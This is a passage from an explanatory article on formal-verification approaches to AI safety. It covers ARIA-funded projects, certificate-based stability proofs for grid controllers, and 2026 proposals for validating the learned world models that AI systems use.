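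ARIA has done less to test world models of physical systems. Nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025). ARIA is letting these projects finish but has dropped the planned second phase. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's summary doesn't report how closely the models match real deliveries.

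The agency has also funded 22 theory projects to "formally model and soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. If the projects succeed, engineers will have better ways to write conservative models, but they will still need measurements to show that a particular model is conservative enough. Ammann recognises that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For scientific models such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to checking consistency. That is a much weaker test, since the gravity-only model is consistent but inaccurate.

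Physical control remains a longer-term aim. Ammann mentions neural networks that control power grids, where proving stability directly may be impractical. An AI could instead search for a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies stability and which a small trusted program can check. This would make the proof easier but would add no evidence that the grid model is accurate.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) discusses the models that AI systems learn in order to predict their surroundings. Such a model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions. To judge safety, engineers also need to know what happens when visibility or sensor quality changes, and whether the system is still within its tested limits. Zou plans to address this with models that represent causes and operating limits explicitly, but her June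 2026 article only announces them.

A month later, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposed that whoever deploys an AI system should first validate any learned environment used to train, test or guide it. The validation would be for the intended use, and would include measuring how well the results carry over to real conditions and how the system behaves at the edge of the model's competence. The intended use and the edge of competence are close to the engineers' ideas of a context of use and a domain of validation. The proposal doesn't set a limit on the error, so a developer who claimed an e of 10⁻⁸ would still have to justify it.
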